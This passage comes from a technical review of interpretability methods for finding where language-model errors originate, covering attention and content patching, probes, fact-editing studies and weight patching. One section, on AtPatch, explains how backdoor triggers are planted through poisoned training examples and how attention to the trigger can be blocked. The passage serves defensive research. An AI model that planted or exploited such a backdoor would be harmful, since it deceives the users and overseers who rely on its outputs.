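$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z}).$$

Comparing a probe with the model's answer combines two steps: computing the logits from the final activation and choosing an answer from the logits. To separate them, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its candidate logits. On 193 errors of the fully trained model, the classifiers were right 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, respectively, and their average losses did not differ detectably. This small test gives no sign that the model loses the right answer between its final activation and its logits, but it does not prove that the logits contain all the information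 in the activation.

In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the probe read the final layer, after all the heads had acted. On errors, head L8H10 in Pythia still put 0.40 of its attention on the current value. A head's output mixes information from the tokens it attends to, so a later probe might find the current value because the head had partly attended to it. Finding "reading" in the final layer therefore doesn't show that the head had the information needed to choose "reading" over "visual".

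To test that, one would place probes at the head's inputs. The query-side probe should detect that the latest value is needed, and the key-side probe should detect that "reading" replaced an earlier choice. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In Karim and colleagues' results on the two-key task, the final-layer probe reached 73.9%, while a probe halfway through the model reached only 8.3% at the same token.

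Even a probe in the right place needs a causal test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) discusses earlier work on amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information a probe reads and measure how behaviour changes. How well a probe reads information may not match how much the task depends on it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of corrupted values in reasoning, reports that removing the corrupted value lowered the probe's corruption detection rate from 96–100% to 32–39% without a proportional gain in accuracy.

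*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same tokens affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. A probe at an attention head's input could also miss a recency signal that the head uses, or find one that the head doesn't use.

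## When the fault lies in the content, or in content and attention together

The heads behind the outdated answers in Pythia-160M would have promoted the current value if they had attended to it. In other errors, a head may attend to the right position but read damaged information there, or no single head may be responsible for the wrong token. Four studies from 2026 report errors that correcting attention did not fix, or that several components produced in parallel.

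### A background sound from the first message

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't They Remember?*, studied language models that take recorded audio as input. In the test dialogues, the user's first message is a spoken sentence with one background sound, such as rain, mixed in. The later messages have no background sound, and the model must finally answer a text question by picking the sound from four options. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 70% of the time when the question came immediately, and 56% in dialogues of 16 turns. Its accuracy on a fact spoken in the first message fell less, from 92% to 84%.

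The model retained some information about the right sound even when it answered wrongly. On 16-turn dialogues that it got wrong, a probe on the last token at layer 25 of 28 picked the right sound out of ten 48% of the time. Xiao and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 10%. A probe that only detected which four sounds the question offered could reach about 25%, which is still well below 48%.

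The researchers then tried two repairs on failed dialogues. In one, they overwrote the last token's whole residual stream at layer 25 with the vector from another dialogue of the same length:

| Source of the inserted vector | Accuracy at 16 turns |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 13% |
| Different sound | 17% |
| Same sound, answered wrongly | 22% |
| Same sound, answered correctly | 75% |

In Qwen2-Audio, vectors from correctly answered dialogues raised accuracy only to 30–45%.

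The other repair made the last token attend more to the first message. Adding $\log v$ to an attention score multiplies that position's weight by $v$ before the softmax normalizes the weights. With $v = 8$, a message that had 5% of the attention gets about 30%. In the main test, boosting the first message in the last layer raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points, a net gain of one answer among the 80 failed dialogues of each length. Boosting a random message instead changed accuracy by −1.3 to +1.2 points.

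Xiao and colleagues conclude that the representation is at fault and that misdirected attention is unlikely to be the main cause. But boosting attention in the last layer could not have revealed an earlier routing fault, because no later head remains to use the information it brings in. In long dialogues, the probes begin to find the sound at the last token mainly in layers 16 to 21, and failed and successful runs already differ in layers 6 to 20. If a head in layer 12 reads the wrong message, extra attention in layer 28 is too late to correct the error.

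Xiao and colleagues also tried boosts in earlier layers, as far back as eight layers before the patched one, and the best gain was 3.7 points. That is some evidence against a simple shortage of attention late in the network. But each boost changed only what the last token attended to in a single layer. In Gandikota and colleagues' vision-language model, text tokens picked up the answer first and passed it on. None of the boosts would fix a fault in that kind of relay.

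The patch has the opposite weakness of replacing too much. By layer 25, the last token's vector probably contains the chosen answer, so a vector from a dialogue in which the model chose "rain" supplies "rain". That would explain every row of the table, since the other two kinds of vector supply a wrong answer. Patching eight layers earlier gained at most 7 points. The patch also overwrites everything earlier heads copied to the last token, so a recovery to 75% is just as likely after an attention fault as after a content fault.

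To separate the two, one could copy only the attention patterns of layers 6 to 20 from a successful run and leave the failed run's values in place. The study's attention statistics do not separate them. One compares dialogues of different lengths, not failures with successes. Another shows that failed and successful runs spread 90% of their attention over about the same number of turns (10.15 and 10.25), but these may not be the same turns.

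### Misspelled words and a two-by-two test

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, did restore attention throughout the network. They added typing errors to questions, such as swapping two adjacent letters to turn "problem" into "porblem". Swapping letters in 10% of the words reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.5% to 56.9%. When they added fillers such as "um" instead, accuracy was 84.0%.

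A misspelling usually breaks a word into unusual fragments, so the vectors at those positions change. The fragments also attract attention, often more than their share of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues therefore crossed the two changes on 100 GSM8K problems per model:

| | Attention from the misspelled run | Attention from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| **Misspelled tokens** | Ordinary failed run | Attention restored |
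| **Clean tokens** | Content restored | Both restored |

"Content" here means the token vectors that enter the first layer. To restore attention, the researchers took the scores of every head in every layer from the run with correct spelling. If a word had split into three fragments, giving each fragment the word's score would triple the word's weight, so they subtracted $\log 3$ from each fragment's score. With this correction, the fragments' share of attention fell from 0.121 to 0.089, close to the 0.079 in the run with correct spelling.

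The next table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered. The last column is the recovery from both repairs minus the sum of the two separate recoveries.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Attention only | Content only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | 56% | 71% | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% | 25% | 54% | 54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | 45% | 132 |
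| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | 21% | −50% | 93 |

Correct attention over misspelled tokens helped in no model and did statistically clear harm in all but Mistral. Restoring the content alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both attention and content recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models. Qwen is the exception, but it lost only 14 problems, so each problem counts for 7 percentage points of recovery. Its interval for restoring both runs from −300% to +18%. Qwen3.5 also uses a different mechanism in place of attention in some layers.

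Zhu and colleagues suggest that correct attention makes things worse because a head then reads the right place but retrieves the wrong token's information. The model may also need unusual attention to piece the fragments back together, and the clean pattern doesn't provide it. In a separate test on Llama, reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points.

A small example shows how this prevents us from dividing the blame between attention and content. Suppose a head's contribution to the right answer is its attention weight on one word multiplied by how strongly that word's content supports the answer. In the failed run, the damaged word supports a wrong answer, so the contribution is 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. In the clean run it is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the gap is 1.9.

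- Restoring only the attention gives 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, a change of −0.5.
- Restoring only the content gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, a change of +0.9.

The two changes add up to 0.4. The other 1.5 appears only when both are right, and there is no reason to credit it to either one alone.

The Llama results have the same structure. Restoring attention first lowers recovery by 41 points, but restoring it after the content raises recovery by 15. Restoring the content adds 56 points if it comes first and 112 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives −13 for attention and 84 for content. These sum to the 71 points gained by restoring both, but −13 is not the effect of attention on either damaged or clean tokens.

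The bottom-right cell is less informative than it looks. Clean token vectors and clean attention together determine nearly everything else in the network, so restoring both should almost reproduce the clean run. The shortfall from 100% probably reflects the imperfect alignment between prompts of different lengths. It is also unclear from the published protocol whether the researchers held the damaged attention fixed when they restored only the content. If the model recomputed its attention from the clean tokens, the content-only cell also measures the effect of that new attention.

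Some of the failures may come from the prompt rather than the model. When a typing error hit a number, a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the prompt no longer contains the original number, so no step inside the model could have caused the fault.

Another test gives more direct evidence that diverted attention does little harm by itself. Zhu and colleagues took problems with irrelevant sentences added and misspelled either the relevant text or an irrelevant passage of equal length. The resulting fragments attracted attention in both cases, but accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the relevant text was misspelled and by only 2.5 when the irrelevant passage was.

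### Two heads that push the same way

Several independent factors can also contribute to an error. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Pythia-1B eight labelled examples followed by a description such as "barks, fetches sticks", which the model had to label "dog" or "cat". With balanced labels, it labelled 56% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", it got none right. Five other models scored 12% or less.

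Liu copied attention outputs at the last token from balanced prompts into matched all-"cat" prompts. Doing this in layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, compared with 44.3% in the balanced prompts, for a reported recovery of 98.4%. As a control, Liu tested all 560 possible sets of three layers. The sets averaged 18.0% recovery, and only 1.4% of them exceeded 80%. Patching the best four of the model's 128 heads recovered 87.6%, while patching only the best head recovered 16.7%.

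Liu took the two heads whose outputs most directly favoured "cat", head 5 in layer 10 and head 2 in layer 11, and tested whether the earlier one acted through the later one. If it did, a change passed only along the path between them should reproduce much of the earlier head's effect. Path patching showed that only 1.6% of the effect was mediated this way. Correcting the earlier head would therefore leave the later one favouring "cat" almost as strongly as before.

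The results for whole layers also suggest that the layers contribute in parallel. Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 one at a time recovered 47.8%, 25.9% and 42.4%. These add up to 116%, close to the 98% to 114% that Liu measured for the three together. If each layer acted only through the next, patching any one of them would recover nearly everything, and the sum would approach 300%.

The 1.6% applies to only one pair of heads, and head 2 in layer 11 is not among the eight heads that recovered most when patched. Links from the effective heads in layers 7 and 8 to those in layer 10 could still be strong. Two parallel heads can also share an earlier cause, since both may read the same component's output.

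Setting the heads that most directly favoured "cat" to zero did not reduce the errors. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on balanced prompts fell. One would expect this if other heads also push towards "cat".

This is also not clearly a case of attending to the wrong token. All eight labels in the failed prompt are "cat", so a head that moves its attention from one label to another still copies "cat". The balanced prompts contain "dog" labels, and the patched outputs may carry information from them that the failed prompt lacks.

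### Sign errors in long calculations

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines errors in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then calculates correctly from there. The study tests five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus where a plus belonged and answered 323 instead of 83.

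The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign. They then removed the outputs of single heads at that position. For the MLPs, they removed only the component of the output along a direction that separates minus from plus, first in one layer and then in five selected layers at once. The table shows how far the lead fell on wrong solutions they had not used to choose the layers.

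| Model and task | Strongest single head | Strongest single MLP | Five selected MLPs | Five random MLPs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | 0.03 | 1.79 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, integration | Not tested | 3.46 | 7.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | 0.17 | 0.46 | 2.52 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.91 | −0.03 |

Removing a single head never reversed a sign, and in Qwen, neither did removing all the heads of layer 77 at once. Several MLPs in Qwen appear to write the same sign in parallel, so removing one changes little and removing five changes much more. In Llama, removing a single layer matters, but removing all five has about twice the effect of removing the strongest one.

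This pattern does not hold in every case. In Phi-4-14B, removing the selected MLPs on determinants lowered the lead by only 0.19, while removing random sets lowered it by 2.70. On integration problems in Gemma, removing all the candidate heads that pushed towards the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80, almost as much as removing the five MLPs did. Attention therefore matters more there than the results for single heads suggest.

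Agarwal and colleagues conclude that attention does not carry the sign. Their tests support this at the position of the sign, for the 5 to 12 heads they tried per model. But to choose the sign in a determinant, an MLP needs information about which term the model has reached, and only attention can bring that information from other tokens. The researchers argue that an inherited mistake would be visible in the middle layers, where they saw no clear lead for the written sign. Their measure, though, would detect a mistake only if the model already encoded it as a preference for one of the two sign tokens, so it would miss a miscounted term.

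Even the largest joint effect rarely changed the answer. On Llama's integration errors, removing the five MLP contributions lowered the average lead from 14.61 to 7.52, but the lead changed sign in only one of 21 cases.

The researchers then steered the models by subtracting the minus direction at the located layers, at up to three times the basic strength. On integration problems, the highest strength changed 21 of 26 wrongly written minus signs in Llama and 69 of 91 in Mistral-Small-24B. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 across all models and tasks. Steering had little effect on Phi, changing 4 of 108 on integration and 6 of 173 on determinants.

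Yet Phi's errors were the most sharply localised. In 97% of the determinant errors and all of the integration errors with a clear lead, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. Phi's wrong signs on determinants had a median lead of 17.8 logits, and about 15 late layers helped write them. Replacing the outputs of the top 15 with their average values lowered the lead by only 1.34. The researchers could not tell from the depth at which the sign appeared whether they could change it there.

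Where steering worked, it removed correct minus signs as well as wrong ones. In Llama's determinant calculations, the same intervention reversed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction evidently represents "minus" whether or not the sign is correct, so correcting a wrong sign by steering doesn't identify the step that caused the error.

### Result patterns for the four kinds of fault

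Attention and content need separate tests at the same component, in the layers where the failed and successful runs diverge. The results then point to different faults:

| Kind of fault | Restoring attention only | Restoring content only | Restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Recovers most of the gap | Little effect | Recovers most of the gap |
| Content | Little effect, or harm | Recovers most of the gap | Recovers most of the gap |
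| Joint | Little effect, or harm | Much less than restoring both | Recovers most of the gap |

The outdated answers traced to keys in Pythia-160M fit the first row. The misspelling results for Mistral and Gemma fit the last. Llama's misspelling result is closer to a content fault, since clean content alone recovered 56% of the gap and repairing both content and attention recovered 71%. The acoustic failures can't be placed in the table yet, because nobody has restored attention in the layers where those runs diverge.

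Identifying parallel faults requires comparing components. When faults are parallel, repairing each component recovers part of the gap, the partial recoveries roughly add up, and path patching shows that little of one component's effect passes through the other. Removing just one component may change almost nothing. However, two heads that must both be right can look like a joint fault, because neither repair works alone. Running the two-by-two test inside each head distinguishes these cases, because in a joint fault the head's own output recovers only when both its attention and its content are restored.

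## Whether a repair at the head shows where the fault began

Repairing an answer by restoring a head's attention or content is not enough to conclude that the fault was in that head. Researchers who edit facts in language models used to draw a similar conclusion. They looked for the layer that held a fact, changed its weights, and took a successful edit as a sign that they had found the right place.

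### Editing a fact where tracing did not find it

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, used its results to choose a layer for ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME worked well, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that was because tracing had identified the right layer.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer in a run with a noised subject. They then applied ROME at the same layer to make the model give a false answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. With $p$ for the probability of the false answer, they scored each edit as

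$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, although they should be if tracing finds the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Across the nine layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

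ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for much of the variance, leaving little for tracing to predict. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues tried three more editing methods and four more tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

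Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates over many others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows which layers carry the fact in a normal run, while editing shows where one can change the answer. They do not think this makes tracing wrong. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and edits to MLPs in two models, so it does not directly cover attention heads.

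### Replies from other editing experiments

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in attention heads. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to separate truthful from untruthful answers, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Shifting these heads' outputs in the truthful direction improved the model's answers. The same shift at 16 random heads did much less, and often had no noticeable effect.

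This evidence that the selected heads matter for truthfulness weakened when Wang and Veitch replaced the shift, a crude edit, with the best edit they could train for any given set of heads. Editing only the selected heads then worked about as well as training an edit with no restriction on which heads it changed, but so did editing many of the random sets. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked as well, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

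Editing random heads, the control, had therefore failed only because the edit was weak. When researchers train an edit or search for an effective direction, the repair itself can supply what the model lacked. This is less of a concern in ordinary activation patching, where the experimenter inserts an activation the model computed in a successful run and cannot optimise it. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, so researchers can probably influence it from more places than they can influence a choice between two words.

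Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localization does help if it finds the right step. Methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the output, and editing the components these methods identified was often no better than editing the whole model. The researchers instead searched for the MLP layers that look up a fact before later components extract it and turn it into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy rose rapidly. For other facts, they used path patching to find the MLPs that feed into the components that extract the fact.

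In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, editing the lookup layers gave more durable changes. The old fact was harder to recover, both by asking multiple-choice questions and by retraining the model on half of the edited facts and testing it on the other half. An edit to the extracting components can change the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the old fact available to others. So the location of an edit may have little effect on the measured answer but still affect how far the change extends.

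Results from 2026 are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Layers with stronger tracing effects were also better to edit in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but the relationship was much weaker in Dream (0.33), where edits worked across a wider range of layers. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that knowing where a model represented a fact helped little in predicting how steering would change its answers, while the effect of a weak intervention predicted the effect of stronger ones well. Steering results also varied at the late layers to which Agarwal and colleagues traced the wrong signs, with success rates from 4% to 93% depending on the model.

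*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found a modest benefit from local training when correcting the failures of AI agents. In a Qwen model, training only the layers that causal tests had picked out meant training 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. This corrected the failures almost as well and did less damage to the model's existing abilities. But the depth of those layers did not predict where local training would work in other model families.

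### The case for repairing the site

Many people who repair models do not need to know where a fault began. *AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for models already in use. Retraining is expensive, and editing weights changes the model's behaviour on every input, including those it handled well. The paper proposes treating the attention pattern like the state of a running program, which engineers can correct without stopping the program or rewriting its code.

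Weng and colleagues target two faults. The first is a backdoor, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and labels them with a chosen class, so that the trained model predicts that class whenever the trigger appears. The second is reliance on a protected attribute such as gender. In both cases, they expect the model to give too much attention to the tokens responsible.

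AtPatch averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer and uses a small network to estimate how abnormal the attention to each token is. If a token's score exceeds a threshold, AtPatch replaces the attention to that token with an average from harmless examples and rescales the rest. Otherwise, it leaves the pattern unchanged. Suppose a position gives a flagged trigger token 0.71 of its attention and two other tokens 0.19 and 0.10. If the harmless average is 0.10, the other two rise to about 0.59 and 0.31.

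Training the detector requires examples of abnormal attention, but the defender usually does not know the trigger. The researchers therefore search for the smallest pattern that reliably pushes images into a suspected class. For protected attributes, they change the attribute in an example and keep it if the model's prediction changes.

Their motivating experiment used a backdoored vision transformer that classifies handwritten digits. They took 100 successful attacks and zeroed the attention to one token at a time. Only 3 attacks still succeeded when they did this for the trigger's tokens, compared with an average of 99.3 for other tokens.

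This is good evidence that blocking the trigger stops the attack without general damage to the model, but weak evidence of where the fault is. A trigger can influence other positions only through attention, so blocking attention to it should work whether the poisoned training changed the queries, the keys, the values or an MLP that later processes them.

The method also suits some attention errors better than others. If one of 12 heads gives a token 0.9 of its attention and the others each give it 0.05, the average is only 0.12, so a fault in a single head may go unnoticed. In the running example, a weight of 0.6 on "visual" is wrong only because of a later message, which a detector would have to take into account.

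### The error on 9.8 and 9.11

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a wrong answer that depends on the format of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the question followed "Q:" and the prompt ended with "A:", but it answered correctly in a simpler format that ended with "Answer:".

To find where the two runs diverge, Sandoval converted the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. A clear difference appeared at layer 25 of 32. In the working format, the top prediction became "9", the first token of the right answer, with 22.2% probability. In the failing format, "9" had 0.3%, and the top prediction was "both" with 36.5%. Sandoval asks whether layer 25 causes the failure or is only where the symptoms first become visible.

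Copying whole layers from the working run into the failing one, at and around layer 25, produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output repaired the answer, but only at layer 10. The answer stayed wrong or ambiguous at layers 6 to 9 and wrong at layers 11 to 28. Copying layer 10's attention output from the failing run into the working one produced the error in the working format. Copying layer 10's MLP output into the failing run did not repair the answer.

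If these results hold, layer 25 is not where the error begins, because a change at layer 10 can prevent it. But layer 10 may not be the origin either, because its attention output depends on earlier layers, and Sandoval found a large difference between the formats as early as layer 6.

Tokens from the format rather than the question accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one. Setting this share to values between 40% and 60% did not change the answer, so Sandoval treats the difference as a symptom. This is a reason for caution when using attention maps to find the cause of an error.

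The evidence for the repair is much narrower than the reported 1,000 successes out of 1,000 suggest. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, so repeating a run adds almost no evidence. Only two of the five pairs of numbers tested produced the error in the failing format. The repair worked for one pair (9.8 and 9.11) but not the other (10.9 and 10.11). The claimed 80% success rate across pairs includes three that needed no repair.

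Other details conflict. The introduction describes all 32 heads of layer 10 as necessary, but in a later experiment, any eight even-numbered heads are enough. An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" format as the one that works. The even-numbered result would be surprising in any case, because a head's number doesn't affect the computation.

The controls also don't show how the repair at layer 10 works. Sandoval compared selected neurons with random ones, but in a separate experiment that tried to suppress the error by changing eight neurons. A useful control for the repair would be to insert the attention output from a question about other numbers in the working format. If that also produced the right answer, the repair would be correcting how the model handles the format. Otherwise, the inserted output might be supplying the result of the comparison.

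### One failure route for several faults

The origin of a natural error isn't known in advance, so nobody can check whether a repair was made there. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* by introducing faults at places they chose. Their study concerns numerical faults during training, not wrong answers from a finished model, but its design separates where a fault is introduced from where it is repaired.

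Models often train in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. Training in this format can look normal for a long time and then suddenly collapse. Researchers reproduced such a collapse in GPT-2 small and traced it to the running totals that their program kept while computing the softmax in blocks. All six runs with these totals in bfloat16 collapsed within 1,400 steps, while two runs with more precise 32-bit totals did not.

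Before a collapse, the largest singular value of the query matrix $W_Q$ grew uncontrollably. This value is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. When query vectors become very long, attention scores become extreme and the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token.

In one experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the fault active but corrected the gradients along one route at a time. At every step, they computed the gradients twice from the same weights and text, once with the fault and once without. They then trained one group of weights on the fault-free gradients and the rest on the faulty ones. The table shows the combined results for four model designs.

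| Weights that received clean gradients | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 |
| Queries and keys | 0 of 8 |
| MLPs | 7 of 8 |
| Whole attention block | 0 of 2 |

The one run with clean MLP gradients that did not collapse still ended with a much higher loss than the runs with clean query and key gradients.

This fault was inside the attention computation, so the queries and keys might have been the right place to intervene only because they were close to it. In the other manipulation, the researchers therefore moved the fault and kept the repair the same. They computed attention normally but rounded the gradients of selected weights to a coarse four-bit grid. The repair was to normalise each head's queries and keys, which limits how large the attention scores can become.

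Rounding only the gradients of the MLPs or of the value matrices still made $W_Q$ grow out of control, and all four runs without normalised queries and keys collapsed. None of the four runs with normalisation collapsed, although the rounding continued. Someone who knew only that this repair worked could easily have blamed the query and key weights for a fault in the MLP gradients.

A further test showed that growth in the query and key weights drives the collapse, even though these faults began elsewhere. At each step, the researchers removed the part of the update along the three leading directions of the query and key matrices. The largest singular value of $W_Q$ then stayed between 11 and 15, and no run collapsed. When they removed an equal amount from other directions, that value reached 237 to 491.

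Xie and colleagues take this as an argument for repairing the shared route. Using 32-bit totals in the softmax fixes only the fault in those totals, whereas normalising queries and keys contains all the faults they tried. They also built a controller that switches on the normalisation when attention scores first pass a threshold. In six matched pairs of runs, every run without the controller collapsed and none with it did. Cutting the learning rate at the same moment did not prevent a collapse, so it mattered where they intervened.

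Most conditions had only a few runs, and the models were small by current standards. The researchers also expect the repair to fail for a fault after the last attention layer, because no later queries and keys exist. They still recommend a direct fix, such as the 32-bit totals, where one is available.

### Swapping weights between two models

*Weight Patching* copies the weights of one head or one MLP neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, while keeping the prompt the same. Because it changes the weights directly, it can test a head's own matrices, unlike patching between two prompts.

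The measure is internal, because a single output token says little about whether a model is following an instruction such as writing only in capital letters. The researchers first find the direction that an instruction adds to the trained model's residual stream at a middle or late layer. Let $F$ be the similarity between a model's residual stream and that direction. The score for component $c$ is

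$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})},$$

averaged over prompts. This has the same form as the recovery used for activation patching, but here everything outside the component keeps its base weights.

On the same prompts, the researchers compared weight patching with activation patching, which copied a component's output from the trained model into the base model. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early MLPs. Disabling the heads badly damaged performance, but copying their trained weights into the base model restored little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests.

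One would expect this pattern if the early neurons help produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on. As a check, the researchers traced what feeds the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. On average across six tasks, 34% to 37% of the neurons they found also appeared in the weight-patching results, with similar figures for models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Both rankings depend on how much training changed each neuron's weights, so some of this overlap may come from the method.

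Weight patching tests whether a component's own parameters can produce the missing capability while the rest of the model stays the same. In the two-dimensional example with the faulty key matrix, inserting a correct one from another model would reduce the wrong token's attention from 0.94 to 0.06. If the head's matrices were already correct and the query was wrong because of an earlier error, inserting matching matrices would change nothing.

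As published, however, the method would miss that faulty key matrix, because it exchanges only the query and output matrices of a head. It leaves out keys and values because several heads may share them. It also needs a second model that does the task correctly, and a component's new weights may fail to help because they depend on other parts that training also changed. The researchers warn that the components they find are not the final origin and can be broken down further. They studied how a model acquires a capability and have not yet used the method to diagnose a wrong answer.

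### From a point of control to an origin

A successful repair shows that changing the model at one point is enough to control the answer. Concluding that the error began there also requires evidence about what input the component received and what it could have done with that input.

Suppose moving one head's attention from "visual" to "reading" corrects the running example. If the head's inputs contained a mark that "reading" is newer, in a form the head can use, strengthening that mark should draw attention to "reading", and removing it should reduce that attention. If the mark was missing, the next step is to search the earlier layers that could have written it.

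If the inputs are adequate, changing the head's own matrices while leaving those inputs alone should correct the answer. The correction should also hold on new prompts, because a flexible enough change could simply make the head favour the word "reading". Equally well-optimised changes to other heads are a necessary comparison, because many random heads worked for Wang and Veitch. If those changes work too, the answer can be controlled from several heads, and the repair gives no reason to locate the fault in this one.

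One can also test the diagnosis by creating the suspected fault in runs that succeed. If the diagnosis is right, weakening the head's response to newer values should produce the same mistakes on the same kinds of prompt. This would support the diagnosis but not settle it, because faults in different places can lead to the same failure, as Xie and colleagues' results show.

In practice, a repair where the error appears is often enough when the goal is only to prevent a particular failure, all the known faults pass through that site, and the repair doesn't change correct answers. The late attention adjustment for outdated answers met these conditions on its test prompts. This kind of repair can also suit a backdoor, because the defender may not have access to the poisoned training data.

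The same repair is a poor choice if other parts of the model use the faulty information. If earlier layers encode "visual" as the user's current preference, correcting one head may fix the answer to a direct question, but the model may still build a study plan around diagrams. Asking for the preference in several ways after the repair would reveal this, just as multiple-choice questions revealed facts that an edit had failed to remove.
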